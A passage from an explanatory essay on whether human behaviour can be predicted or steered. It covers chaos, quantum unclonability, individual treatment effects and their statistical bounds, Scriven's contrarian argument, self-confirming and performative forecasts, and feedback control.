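Statistical predictions can fail as well. According to Heninger and Johnson, some chaotic systems have averages that change unpredictably, and others can settle into very different patterns depending on how they start. A person who joins a religious movement or falls into a depression may act differently for years. If a small accident, such as a conversation on a delayed train, tipped the balance, nobody could have predicted the change from the person's earlier habits.

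AI Impacts seems too pessimistic in suggesting that rules of thumb about how people behave might beat a detailed simulation of someone's neurons for anything more than a second ahead, just as climate averages eventually beat weather simulations. A forecaster could run the simulated brain 1,000 times with different noise and count how often it accepted a certain job offer. If it accepted in 990 runs, the forecaster could be nearly certain of the answer, even though no two runs had the same spikes. Past averages would help less, because the person has never received that offer before. AI Impacts accepts that such sampling might work, but warns that there may be too many possible behaviors to sample, or that their probabilities may themselves shift chaotically. It is unknown how serious these problems are for a yes-or-no decision.

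### Can quantum mechanics prevent a perfect copy?

These limits come from errors in a copy and from noise that arrives later. An ideal predictor might avoid both by copying a person and their surroundings down to the last particle. In a 2013 essay, Scott Aaronson argued that quantum mechanics might make such a copy impossible.

Aaronson imagines a Prediction Game in which a computer scans someone's brain and then tries to predict their choices. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* explains that the difficulty lies in the scan. Under the no-cloning theorem, no device can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Measuring the state generally disturbs it and reveals only part of the information. If some of a person's choices depend on such states, with chaos amplifying their effects, no scan could contain everything a perfect prediction needs.

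A predictor could still know the odds under ordinary quantum randomness. For example, nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the probability exactly. Aaronson is interested in a stronger kind of unpredictability, in which nobody could know even the probabilities. He suggests it might come from quantum states that have survived undisturbed since the early universe, about which no predictor has any information.

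Predictors rarely need a perfect copy. Forecasters predict tomorrow's temperature without knowing the quantum state of any raindrop, and a husband can predict his wife's order at their usual restaurant without a scan of her brain. The theorem matters only for acts that depend on details a good but imperfect copy would miss.

It is also unclear whether the brain amplifies quantum effects in a way that non-quantum physics can't describe. Some birds seem to navigate by a magnetic sense that relies on the quantum states of electrons, but AI Impacts knows of no evidence for anything similar in the human brain. It reports that practically all neuroscientists expect a non-quantum description to capture everything relevant to behavior, but considers it plausible that no such description exists. Aaronson is also tentative, writing in *My podcast with Dan Faggella* of what "might be the unclonability,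 unpredictability, and unrewindability of our minds."

Heat could make brains unpredictable without any special quantum effect, provided that no predictor can track individual molecules. AI Impacts argues that none can, because a predictor that did could sort fast molecules from slow ones and create a temperature difference without doing any work, which would break the second law of thermodynamics. But physicists' standard answer to this puzzle is that storing and erasing the information uses at least as much energy as the sorting gains. The law therefore allows a predictor to track molecules, but doing so takes energy. Tracking them throughout a living brain, without overheating it or changing what the person does, is a much harder problem that no one knows how to solve.

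### Which acts are out of reach?

If chaos does amplify molecular noise enough to affect behavior, it rules out near-certain forecasts of acts that a slight difference could change, such as the exact moment a man will get up from his chair, the wording of his next joke, or which of two equally appealing sandwiches he will buy tomorrow. It would still allow near-certain forecasts of things he would do despite almost any such difference, such as going to work on Monday or refusing to hurt his child.

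Important decisions can fall into either group. A woman who has wanted to leave her husband for years may be certain to go, while another may be so torn that her mood on one evening determines whether she leaves. A predictor with excellent data could perhaps tell which woman is undecided, but not what she will decide.

Chaos outside the brain can also disrupt a firm plan. A man may be determined to fly to his sister's wedding in three weeks, but a storm that no forecaster can yet foresee may cancel the flight. The longer the horizon, the more such events a predictor would have to get right, although many will not affect what the person does.

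Chaos doesn't explain why existing forecasts miss stable facts that an interviewer could have recorded, such as the help Lola got from her neighbor.

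## Can anyone know how one person will respond to an intervention?

To choose an intervention well, whether to heal someone or to manipulate them, one has to predict both what will happen if the person receives it and what would happen if they didn't. A doctor can't choose a drug just by predicting that a patient will recover after taking it, because the patient might have recovered anyway. Similarly, a campaigner can correctly predict that a man who always votes will vote after reading a leaflet, but the leaflet won't have affected whether he votes.

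Statisticians call these the person's potential outcomes. The individual treatment effect is the difference between them:

$$\text{effect on person } u = Y_1(u)-Y_0(u)$$

The effect of an intervention on person $u$ is $Y_1(u) - Y_0(u)$, where $Y_1(u)$ is the person's outcome with the intervention and $Y_0(u)$ is the outcome without it. If the intervention is a leaflet and the outcome is 1 for voting and 0 for not voting, the effect is +1 for someone the leaflet persuades to vote, −1 for someone it discourages from voting, and 0 for someone who would do the same either way. The effect also depends on the alternative, since a leaflet may work well compared with no contact but badly compared with a phone call.

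Anyone can check an ordinary forecast by waiting to see what happens, but waiting never reveals an individual treatment effect, because nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the treatment. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. If a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic program, her teachers will see her test score at the end of it, but never the score she would have had after a year on the standard program.

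Holland describes two ways around the problem. The statistical solution compares different people to estimate an average effect, rather than the effect on any one person. The scientific solution relies on the assumption that something stays constant. For example, a man who flicks a switch and sees a lamp come on concludes that he lit it, because he assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Both solutions rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

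### What a randomized trial leaves open

Suppose researchers randomly choose half of a large group and send them a message asking them to give blood. Of those who get the message, 50% give blood, compared with 30% of the others. Because chance decided who got it, the two halves should be alike in other respects, so the message raised the donation rate by 20 percentage points. This doesn't show that it persuaded 20% of people and made no difference to the rest, because it may have persuaded more than 20% and put some others off.

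The trial doesn't show that. Let $b$ be the share of people the message persuades, $h$ the share it puts off, and $a$ the share who give blood either way. Then $a+b$ is 50% and $a+h$ is 30%, so $b-h$ is 20%. Since $h$ can't be negative, the message persuades at least 20%. Since $a$ can't be negative either, it persuades at most 50% and puts off at most 30%. The table shows the two extremes, which would produce the same trial results.

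| Type of person | If the message puts nobody off | If it puts off as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Gives blood only with the message | 20% | 50% |
| Gives blood only without the message | 0% | 30% |
| Gives blood either way | 30% | 0% |
| Never gives blood | 50% | 20% |

If $p_1$ is the rate with the intervention and $p_0$ the rate without it, the general rule is

$$\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)\;\le\; b\;\le\;\min(p_1,\;1-p_0)$$

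A trial with a million participants would measure the 50% and the 30% more precisely but would not narrow the range between the extremes, because no participant contributes to both figures.

Doctors often summarize a trial by the "number needed to treat", the number of people who must get a treatment for one of them to benefit. They usually calculate it as one divided by the average effect, which gives five messages here. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, point out that this formula is correct only if the treatment harms nobody. At the other extreme, half the messages would persuade someone and nearly a third would put someone off.

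### How far personal data narrow the range

Facts about the participants can help. Suppose half of the people in the blood trial had given blood before, and the researchers apply the same rule to each half separately.

| | Give blood with the message | Give blood without it | Persuaded | Put off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous donors | 90% | 40% | 50–60% | 0–10% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 20% | 0–10% | 10–20% |
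| Both together | 50% | 30% | 25–35% | 5–15% |

The range for the share persuaded has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10, and the researchers now know that the message puts off at least 5% of people. Sorting people by whether they had given blood before helps because it strongly predicts what they do. Sorting them by eye color would presumably give rates of 50% and 30% in every group and leave the range unchanged.

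The average effect among previous donors, an increase of 50 percentage points, is a conditional average treatment effect, which is the average effect among people who share the same recorded traits. A trial can estimate such averages, and they can be very useful, for example to a hospital that chooses treatments by age and test results. But individual donors respond differently. The message persuades most of them, leaves many unaffected and may discourage a few, and the records don't show how the next donor will respond.

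Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out the narrowest range that any given set of recorded traits allows for the share of people an intervention harms. The data give an exact figure only if, for practically everyone, the traits predict with certainty the person's outcome with the intervention, without it, or both. In a simulation with seven traits, the range was 0% to 50% when the traits predicted nothing, and it narrowed toward 25% as they became more predictive.

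Kallus also applied the method to a French experiment in which unemployed people received either the standard services or extra counseling from a public or private provider. The results without personal data were consistent with the extra counseling having stopped nobody from finding work within six months. Using data on participants' traits, Kallus showed that it must have stopped some people, although the traits were not very informative. The calculation doesn't identify these people, but Kallus suggests starting the search among those whose traits go with an average effect of zero or below.

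The Fundamental Problem is therefore a smaller obstacle for someone who can already predict both outcomes well. If people exactly like a certain woman give blood 99% of the time with the message and 1% without it, the chance that she would give blood only if she received the message is between 98% and 99%.

Neural noise would make the message's effect uncertain again, even with a perfect simulation of a man's brain. With fresh noise in every run, the simulated man might give blood in 50% of runs with the message and 30% of runs without it. The chance that the real man would give blood only if he read the message could then be anything from 20% to 50%. Researchers could run the simulation with and without the message using the same noise, and count how often the message changed the result. But that count would describe the real man only if the same noise would have occurred in his brain whether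 or not he read the message, and nobody could check this.

### Do decisions need the missing outcome?

Mueller and Pearl think people's own choices can reveal some of what a trial does not show. Their hypothetical example includes a drug for a deadly disease, a trial of the drug, and a later survey of patients who could choose whether to take it.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survive if the trial gives them the drug | 49% | 49% |
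| Survive if the trial withholds the drug | 21% | 21% |
| Take the drug when free to choose | 70% | 70% |
| Survive among those who choose it | 27% | 70% |
| Survive among those who avoid it | 70% | 70% |

In the trial, men and women look the same. Adding the survey shows that the drug affects them very differently. For 100 men, the reasoning goes like this:

1. When free to choose, 70 men take the drug and 49 of them survive. According to the trial, 49 would survive if all 100 took it. Those 49 choosers are therefore the only men who can survive on the drug, and the 30 who avoid it would all die if they took it.
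2. Of the 30 who avoid it, 21 survive. The drug would have killed these 21.
3. According to the trial, 21 men would survive if nobody took the drug. The 21 surviving avoiders already account for all of them, so every chooser would have died without it. The drug saved the 49 choosers who survived.

The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. By the same reasoning, it saves 28% of women and kills none. The survey helps because people's wishes reflect things the trial didn't record, such as how ill they felt.

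The argument assumes that the drug works the same way whether a patient chooses it or a researcher assigns it, and that the trial and the survey cover the same kind of people. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that medical experts rarely rely on the first assumption, because the hopes and fears created by taking part in a trial can affect the result. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), which derives such bounds in general form, adds that they are valid for policy only if the process behind the outcomes doesn't change over time.

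Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". Their main objection is practical. A doctor who knows only that a patient is a man should give him the drug, because 49% of men survive with it and 21% without it. A doctor who worried about the 21% who survive without it might insist that a drug save at least three times as many people as it kills. That doctor would withhold the drug from men, and 28 more out of every 100 men would die. If the aim is to save as many people as possible, a doctor needs to know only the average effect among similar patients.

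They also doubt that the data would ever be good enough. In one large arthritis study, some clinics compared a new drug with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical rules. The patients in the two parts still differed in important ways at the start, and those who took the new drug had different results in each part. A trial and a survey would usually differ far more than these two parts did.

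The exact percentages for men and women also depend on carefully chosen numbers. When Dawid and Senn changed the survey figures but kept the trial results, they could say only that the drug saved between 28% and 40% of patients and killed between 0% and 12%. The invented men are a special case because their wishes perfectly predict one of the outcomes. A doctor treating such men would do better to ask each one whether he wanted the drug, because following their wishes would save 70 out of 100, as it did in the survey.

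Mueller and Pearl argue that patients care about more than averages. They compare a drug that affects nobody with one that saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%, and expect many people to fear the second. But if 10% of untreated patients die, a patient who can't tell which group he belongs to has a 10% chance of dying whether he takes either drug or neither. If he only wants to survive, Dawid and Senn seem to be right that the difference between the drugs shouldn't matter to him.

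Whether a drug does nothing to anyone or kills 10% of patients and saves others might matter to a doctor who thinks that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that decisions based on such preferences can be coherent, and argues that statisticians should not tell people which preferences to have. The difference also matters to researchers. If the drug kills 10% of patients, a test that identified them would save lives, but if it does nothing to anyone, there is no point in looking for a way to tell patients apart.

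Dawid and Senn's deeper objection is that it makes sense to speak of both outcomes as real only in a deterministic universe like Laplace's. If chance in a man's brain helps determine whether he gives blood, there may be no fact about what he would have done without the message, only a probability. Then even a predictor with complete information couldn't know the message's effect on him.

### Does the same drug affect people differently?

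If an intervention had nearly the same effect on everyone, the average effect would be a good forecast for each person. Some patients improve greatly on antidepressants and others hardly at all, but this doesn't by itself show that the drugs' effect differs between individuals, because patients on placebo (a dummy pill) also vary widely. Some of them recover on their own, and some enter a trial at an unusually bad moment and would soon have felt better anyway. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, note that the variation among patients on antidepressants encourages people to assume that the drugs' effect varies too.

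Researchers have therefore compared how widely the results vary in the two groups. Reviews of trials traditionally compare only the averages, which Howes and Chapman (2024), in *Understanding variability*, warn can hide important effects and subgroups. If a drug improves everyone's score by the same two points, it shifts the whole range of results without widening it. In general, the standard deviations (SD) of the results obey

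$$\mathrm{SD}_{\text{drug}}^2=\mathrm{SD}_{\text{placebo}}^2+\mathrm{SD}_{\text{effect}}^2+2\rho\,\mathrm{SD}_{\text{placebo}}\,\mathrm{SD}_{\text{effect}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between how much a patient would improve on placebo and how much the drug would add. If the two are unrelated, any variation in the drug's effect across patients makes results more spread out in the drug group than in the placebo group.

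In 2019, Plöderl and Hengartner compared the spread of outcomes in the drug and placebo groups of a large collection of antidepressant trials and found no evidence that the drugs' effect varied between patients. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, reanalyzed 169 of these trials, with 58,687 patients. The standard deviation of outcomes was about the same in the drug and placebo groups, with a ratio of 1.00 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.02). The average effect was about 2 points on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 52, probably too little for a doctor to notice.

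A treatment can affect people differently even when outcomes are equally spread in both groups. The imaginary drug that saves 10% of patients and kills another 10% leaves the death rate, and therefore the spread, the same in both groups. Volkmann and colleagues calculated how much the effect of antidepressants could vary if the true ratio were 1.02, the top of their interval. The last column assumes the effects follow a bell curve.

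| Correlation between improvement on placebo and the drug's effect | Largest possible SD of the effect, in points | Patients who gain more than 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.1% |
| −0.2 | 3.7 | 9% |
| −0.4 | 6.5 | 22% |
| −0.6 | 9.4 | 30% |
| −1.0 | 15.5 | 37% |

A negative correlation means that patients who would improve least without the drug benefit most from it. Volkmann and colleagues think that a strong negative correlation is unlikely and that a nearly constant effect is the simplest explanation. Some negative correlation seems likely, since the drug can't further improve a patient who would recover fully on placebo. But the larger figures imply that many patients would do worse on the drug than on placebo, about 38% of them with a correlation of −0.4 and an SD of 6.5 points.

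*Individual Differences in Response to Antidepressants* reached much the same conclusion from 91 trials. Results varied 2% more among patients on the drugs than among those on placebo. That difference could easily be chance, but the data were also compatible with drug effects that varied between patients with a standard deviation of up to 16.1 points.

Unequal spreads are more informative, because an effect that is the same for everyone can't produce them. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* reports that in 11 trials of computer-based therapy for depression, the variance (the square of the SD) was 18% lower among treated patients than among the others. That would fit a therapy that mainly helps people who would otherwise have done worst, although the 95% interval just reached no difference. Single trials are usually too small to detect such differences.

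Other researchers compare the whole range of results instead of just its width. Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle (2023), in *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response*, used records of 57,313 people with severe depression from 232 trials submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. They ranked patients in the drug and placebo groups by how much they improved, then compared those at the same rank. At every rank they checked, symptoms fell by 3 to 14 percentage points more on the drugs than on placebo. Near the middle, symptoms fell by 52.0% on the drugs and 38.5% on placebo.

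This would show that antidepressants help nearly everyone a little only if each patient would have had the same rank in the other group, which nobody can observe. If their ranks would have differed, the effects vary more from patient to patient than the comparison suggests. Stone and colleagues, who had assembled the records, assumed instead that patients fall into three natural types, and estimated that about 15% benefit substantially from the drugs. The same trials are compatible with either a small benefit for nearly everyone or a large benefit for a few.

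Siegel, Zhong and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked for the drug company Sumitomo Pharma, also matched patients by rank in *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials*. They tested 23 treatment groups and found signs of varying effects in several, even where the spreads were nearly equal. In a trial of the antidepressant venlafaxine, the drug and placebo groups differed mainly in the middle of the ranking. With 23 tests, chance would produce about one such result. The finding for dasotraline, a drug tested against binge eating, is more convincing because the same pattern appeared in a second trial. This is evidence against treating equal spreads as proof of equal effects, but it doesn't show which patients the drug helped.

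### Trying both on the same person

A more direct approach is to give one person the treatment and a placebo in turn. In a repeated crossover trial, a woman with insomnia might take a sleeping pill some weeks and an identical-looking placebo others, in random order and without knowing which is which. If she sleeps longer in nearly all the weeks with the real pill, it probably works for her.

Holland sets out two assumptions that make such a comparison valid. First, her sleep without the pill must not depend on which week it is. If her neighbor's baby is born halfway through the trial, the later weeks will differ from the earlier ones whatever she takes. Second, earlier treatment must not affect her later sleep. If the pill stays in her body, or if stopping it causes a few bad nights, the placebo weeks won't show how she would sleep if she had never taken it. Leaving a gap between treatments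 reduces this carry-over, and repeating the comparison in random order makes changes in her circumstances less likely to always favor the same treatment.

If the patients who benefit most from a treatment the first time benefit most again when it is repeated, the difference between them and other patients is probably lasting rather than due to chance. Dawid and Senn describe a trial by Shumaker and Metzler, who gave every participant two versions of a drug twice and measured how much of it reached the blood. There was no evidence that the difference between the versions varied from person to person. The average across all participants predicted a participant's result better than that person's own measurements did.

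Personal data can do worse than a group average because one comparison contains so much noise. The best forecast for a person combines the two, giving the person's own average a weight of

$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

and the group's average the rest. In this formula, $\tau$ is the SD of the true effects between people, $\sigma$ is the SD of the noise in one comparison, and $n$ is the number of comparisons. Suppose that the sleeping pill's true effects have an SD of 10 minutes a night, and that the noise in comparing one week on the pill with one week on placebo has an SD of 30 minutes. After one comparison, the woman's own result deserves a weight of only 10%. After nine it deserves 50%, and reaching 90% takes 81 comparisons, or more than three years.

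Even then, she would know the pill's average effect on her, not what it will do tonight. The average may be all she needs for a sleeping pill, but an average is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular message will change a particular decision.

Many interventions can't be fairly repeated even once on the same person. A surgeon can't put back a removed appendix to see how the patient would have done with it, and a man who has read an alarming letter about his pension can't unread it. A salesperson can use a customer's reactions to earlier offers to adjust the next one. But if the customer sells her house after the fifth offer, nobody can rerun that week without the offer to find out whether she would have sold it anyway.

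## Can a prediction stay true when the person learns of it?

Hearing a forecast about their own behavior may change what a person does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Performative Prediction* (2023) that economists have long distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can.

A person who always does the opposite of what he hears predicted will falsify any yes-or-no prediction announced to him, however much the predictor knows. A simple computer program can do the same by reading a forecast that a lamp will be "on" or "off" and setting the lamp the other way. The program follows fixed rules, so the failure doesn't depend on chance, neural noise or free will.

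### Scriven's contrarian

Psychologists had always known that they might have to hide some forecasts from their subjects. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Scriven (1965) described a case in which, he argued, the predictor can't reach a correct forecast even if it is kept secret.

The argument needs a contrarian who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between the options. He must also know everything the predictor knows about him, and be able to work out what follows from it before he has to choose. It then runs as follows:

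1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that the contrarian will turn left, and that this is true.
2. The contrarian has the same information, so he works out that the predictor expects him to turn left.
3. He turns right, which contradicts the first step.

The predictor's information must therefore contain a mistake or imply no prediction. Scriven accepts that someone might explain the choice afterwards, and concludes that a deterministic world need not be predictable, even in principle.

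The predictor can't solve the problem by working out the forecast and then reversing it, because the contrarian can work out the reversal too and will violate whichever forecast is final. A third person watching them both could predict the outcome, but only if the contrarian either doesn't want to prove that person wrong too or doesn't know what that person knows. Scriven points out that someone choosing among n options can defeat at most n − 1 predictors. With two options, for example, two predictors who disagree can't both be wrong.

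### Who finishes calculating first?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's argument assumes, without stating it, that the predictor and the contrarian can both have enough computing power at once. The predictor must have enough to finish the forecast, because otherwise the failure shows only that this predictor was too slow, and the contrarian must have enough to duplicate the forecast.

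But to predict the contrarian, the predictor has to work out the result of the contrarian's calculation, which is itself an attempt to work out the result of the predictor's. If each needs at least one more step than the other takes, they can't both finish. For example, a predictor capable of 1,001 steps will succeed against a contrarian capable of 1,000, but a contrarian capable of 1,002 will escape.

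Lewis and Richardson conclude that for any contrarian, there could be a predictor who succeeds, and that for any predictor, there could be a contrarian who escapes prediction. But Scriven's argument requires a single contrarian whom no predictor could predict. Giving the contrarian unlimited time doesn't help, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and neither would ever finish unless the hidden premise is true.

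This reply seems right about secret predictions, and it matters in practice because nobody choosing which way to turn can reproduce a large computer's calculations in his head. It doesn't help a predictor who announces the forecast, because the contrarian can then do the opposite without calculating anything.

### MacKay's argument about belief

Donald MacKay, a British brain researcher, asked whether people would be right to believe a forecast of their own choice. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he considered how scientists can study the brain as they study other mechanical systems. In his argument about choice, he assumes for the sake of discussion that the brain is fully deterministic.

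Suppose a scientist has a complete and correct description of a woman's brain, and has worked out from it that she will accept a job. If she read the description and believed it, her brain would change, because forming a belief changes the brain. The description would then be out of date, and she would be wrong to believe it. The scientist could instead prepare a description that would be correct only if she believed it, but then she would make no mistake by rejecting it. On MacKay's view, there is no description of her brain that she would be both right to believe and wrong to reject, even if an observer who doesn't tell her the prediction can predict her perfectly.

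Unlike Scriven's argument, MacKay's doesn't require a contrarian, but it is much stronger for complete descriptions of a brain than for forecasts of a single act. If the woman would take the job whether or not she believed the forecast "you will take the job," the forecast is true and she would be wrong to reject it.

### Announcements that confirm themselves

Most people respond to forecasts, but not always by defying them. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that publishing an economic forecast would make it wrong by changing what people did. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a published price forecast can still be correct if it accounts for its own effect. Herbert Simon showed the same for election forecasts that year.

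Suppose that Nina is often late for work, and that a colleague tells her each evening how likely she is to be late the next day. A high number makes her set an earlier alarm, and a low one makes her relax. If the colleague announces a probability $p$, her actual chance of being late is

$$R(p)=0.9-0.6p$$

| Announced chance of being late | Actual chance of being late |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 30% | 72% |
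| 56.25% | 56.25% |
| 80% | 42% |
| 100% | 30% |

To find the announcement that comes true, set the actual chance equal to the announced one:

$$p=0.9-0.6p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{0.9}{1.6}=0.5625$$

If the actual chance that a person does something changes without jumps as the announced chance changes, at least one announced chance will stay true after the person learns of it. At an announcement of 0%, the actual chance can't be lower than the announced one, and at 100% it can't be higher, so the two must be equal somewhere from 0% to 100%.

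The colleague could also find the number by trial. If he starts by announcing 90%, Nina will be late on 36% of mornings. If he then announces 36%, she will be late on 68.4%, and if he announces that, she will be late on about 49%. Each error is 60% as large as the one before, so the announcements approach 56.25%. But each step takes many mornings, and Nina has to keep responding in the same way throughout.

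A self-confirming forecast can still be nearly useless. The forecast for Nina is true in the sense that she is late on 56.25% of the mornings when she hears it, but it is hardly better than a coin toss at predicting on which of those mornings she will be late.

The result also does not guarantee that a forecaster can use every kind of information. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

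### When the response jumps

A yes-or-no forecast can't come true if a strict contrarian hears it first, because that person will do the opposite of whatever is forecast. There is no answer between "yes" and "no" that the person's behavior could match.

Announcing a probability helps keep a prediction true only if the person responds to it gradually. Scriven suggested that a contrarian could defeat a statistical forecast by doing something (100 − *r*)% of the time whenever the forecast was *r*%. But this response changes gradually with the forecast, and at 50% it makes the forecast true. A contrarian does better by acting only when the announced chance is 50% or less. His actual chance of acting then drops from 100% to 0% as the forecast rises above 50%, and it never equals the announced chance.

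Scriven objected to Simon's result on the grounds that voters' response to a forecast may jump at 50%, where the forecast winner changes in a two-way election. If some voters abandon a candidate as soon as a poll shows him winning, there may be no forecast that stays correct once published.

Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can get around such jumps by randomizing the forecasts. With the strict contrarian, the forecaster could toss a coin each time to choose between announcing 50% and 50.1%. The contrarian would act whenever he heard 50% and never when he heard 50.1%. Over many occasions, he would act about half the time, in line with the average forecast. But each forecast would be off by about 50 percentage points, and anyone who knew his rule and had heard the announcement could predict his behavior with certainty.

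Perdomo proves that forecasters can efficiently find calibrated forecasts however people respond to them, but also shows that these forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes (an R² of 0).

### Models that change what they predict

Companies often use forecasts without announcing them, and this can also influence the outcome. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that estimates that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. This can happen without the borrower knowing about the forecast, so keeping it secret isn't enough to prevent the influence if somebody acts on it.

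When a model's forecasts change people's behavior, the data it was trained on go out of date. Developers usually respond by retraining it on new data, which changes the forecasts and may change behavior again. A model is performatively stable if this process has come to rest. Writing $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that people produce when a model with settings $\theta$ is in use, the stable settings satisfy

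$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathrm{Error}\big(\theta,\;\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})\big)$$

In words, no other model of the same kind would have a lower error on the data that the stable model itself brings about.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same mathematics can describe a video site with two equally large groups of viewers, fans and others. Suppose that when the site forecasts a 50% chance of watching a certain video for everyone, 70% of the fans and 30% of the others watch it. The site displays the video more prominently to people with higher forecasts, so each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of watching by 0.2 points. A model trained on these results forecasts 70% for fans, but 74% of them then watch. After retraining, it forecasts 74%, and 74.8% watch. With further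 retraining, the forecasts settle at 75% for fans and 25% for the others, matching the percentages who watch.

However, the stable model isn't the most accurate one. If the site forecast 83.3% for fans and 16.7% for the others, 76.7% of fans and 23.3% of the others would watch. These forecasts are too extreme, but they widen the gap between the two groups' viewing rates, which makes individual viewers easier to predict. The average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which improves accuracy by finding patterns in current behavior, from steering, which improves it by changing behavior to make it easier to predict.

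Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if a small change in the model has a sufficiently small effect on people and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

A forecaster may not know that the forecasts affect what people do. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose assigning forecasts to people at random and comparing how they act. If 30% of people act after one forecast and 50% after the other, their formula requires about 46 people in each group to detect the difference. If the rates are 50% and 52%, it requires about 4,800 in each group. Such a test measures only the average effect in a group, so forecasters would rarely have a formula as exact as Nina's for one real person.

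### People who believe an AI has predicted them

People may change their behavior merely because they think a prediction exists. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in four studies with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's paradox. In the basic task, participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. They were told that the second held $3 if an AI system had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Its contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second.

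In the first two studies, between 41% and 45% of participants gave up the sure dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% to 26% when a random process determined the contents. Believing that the AI had made a prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. The AI made no real predictions, and participants had no information about its accuracy. In three imagined situations, such as a job interview, 37% of choices followed the same pattern when a human expert had supposedly made a prediction, 27% when an AI had, and 11% when nobody had.

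In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had "predicted". The prediction was always one box for some participants and always both boxes for the rest. These fixed predictions were right 50.7% of the time in the first round and 59.2% in the last.

Naito and Shirado interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but there is also a simpler explanation for much of it. The improvement came from the group whose second box was always empty, and people who keep finding a box empty have good reason to take the sure dollar as well. Even so, 31% of that group took only the second box in the final round. Participants never heard a forecast before choosing, so the experiment shows the effect of believing in a predictor, not of learning its prediction.

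### How far the limit reaches

A predictor can keep a contrarian from deliberately defying a forecast by keeping it secret, for example by sealing it in an envelope until after the choice. But acting on the forecast may reveal it. Scriven describes an insurance agent who turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver can see that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully as a result.

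The limit also applies only to people who care enough about defying the forecast. Someone might turn their head the other way to spite a psychologist, or bluff at poker because an opponent expects them to fold. Few people would turn down a job they badly wanted or harm their own child just to prove a forecast wrong, so a forecaster could tell them what they will do in such cases and still be nearly certain of being right.

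A strict contrarian is easy to control with false forecasts. A predictor who wants him to turn right only has to announce that he will turn left. Nina's colleague can also make her more punctual by falsely announcing a 100% chance that she will be late, which reduces the actual chance to 30%.

In other cases, a forecaster can choose a forecast that makes itself almost true. Perdomo gives an example in which the chance of an event is always within one percentage point of the announced chance. If the forecaster announces 50%, the outcome is practically a coin toss. If the forecaster announces 0%, the event happens at most 1% of the time, so the forecast is right at least 99 times in 100. The forecaster can therefore be nearly certain of the outcome while knowing only how the person responds to forecasts.

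## Can a person be steered without being predicted accurately?

A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather. It turns the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm, so it can correct for an open window that nobody foresaw. Engineers call this feedback control. The equivalent for people is closed-loop steering, which means influencing someone step by step and adjusting each step to their last response. A salesperson does this by switching arguments when the customer frowns.

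Steering still requires some prediction. If a thermostat is wired backwards, so that cold turns the heating off, a cold room will only get colder. A manipulator likewise has to know roughly which way a push will move someone. Praise may make one employee work harder and another wonder what the boss wants. But a manipulator who can watch the reaction doesn't need to know exactly how far the person will move, because they can correct for an error in the next step.

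### How fast must the corrections come?

Feedback can even keep a chaotic system on course, provided that corrections come faster than errors grow. Suppose that each correction leaves a small error $\varepsilon$, that errors grow at a rate $\lambda$, and that the next correction comes after a time $\tau$. The error stays below the largest tolerable size $\Delta$ if

$$\varepsilon e^{\lambda\tau}<\Delta\quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau<\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

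The right-hand side is the prediction horizon for a forecaster whose starting error is $\varepsilon$. A controller therefore has to predict only as far as the next correction, rather than all the way to the outcome as a forecaster must. On the simplified pinball table, where each bounce multiplies errors by five, someone who could return the ball to within a millimeter of its path after every bounce would keep the error to about five millimeters for as long as the game lasted.

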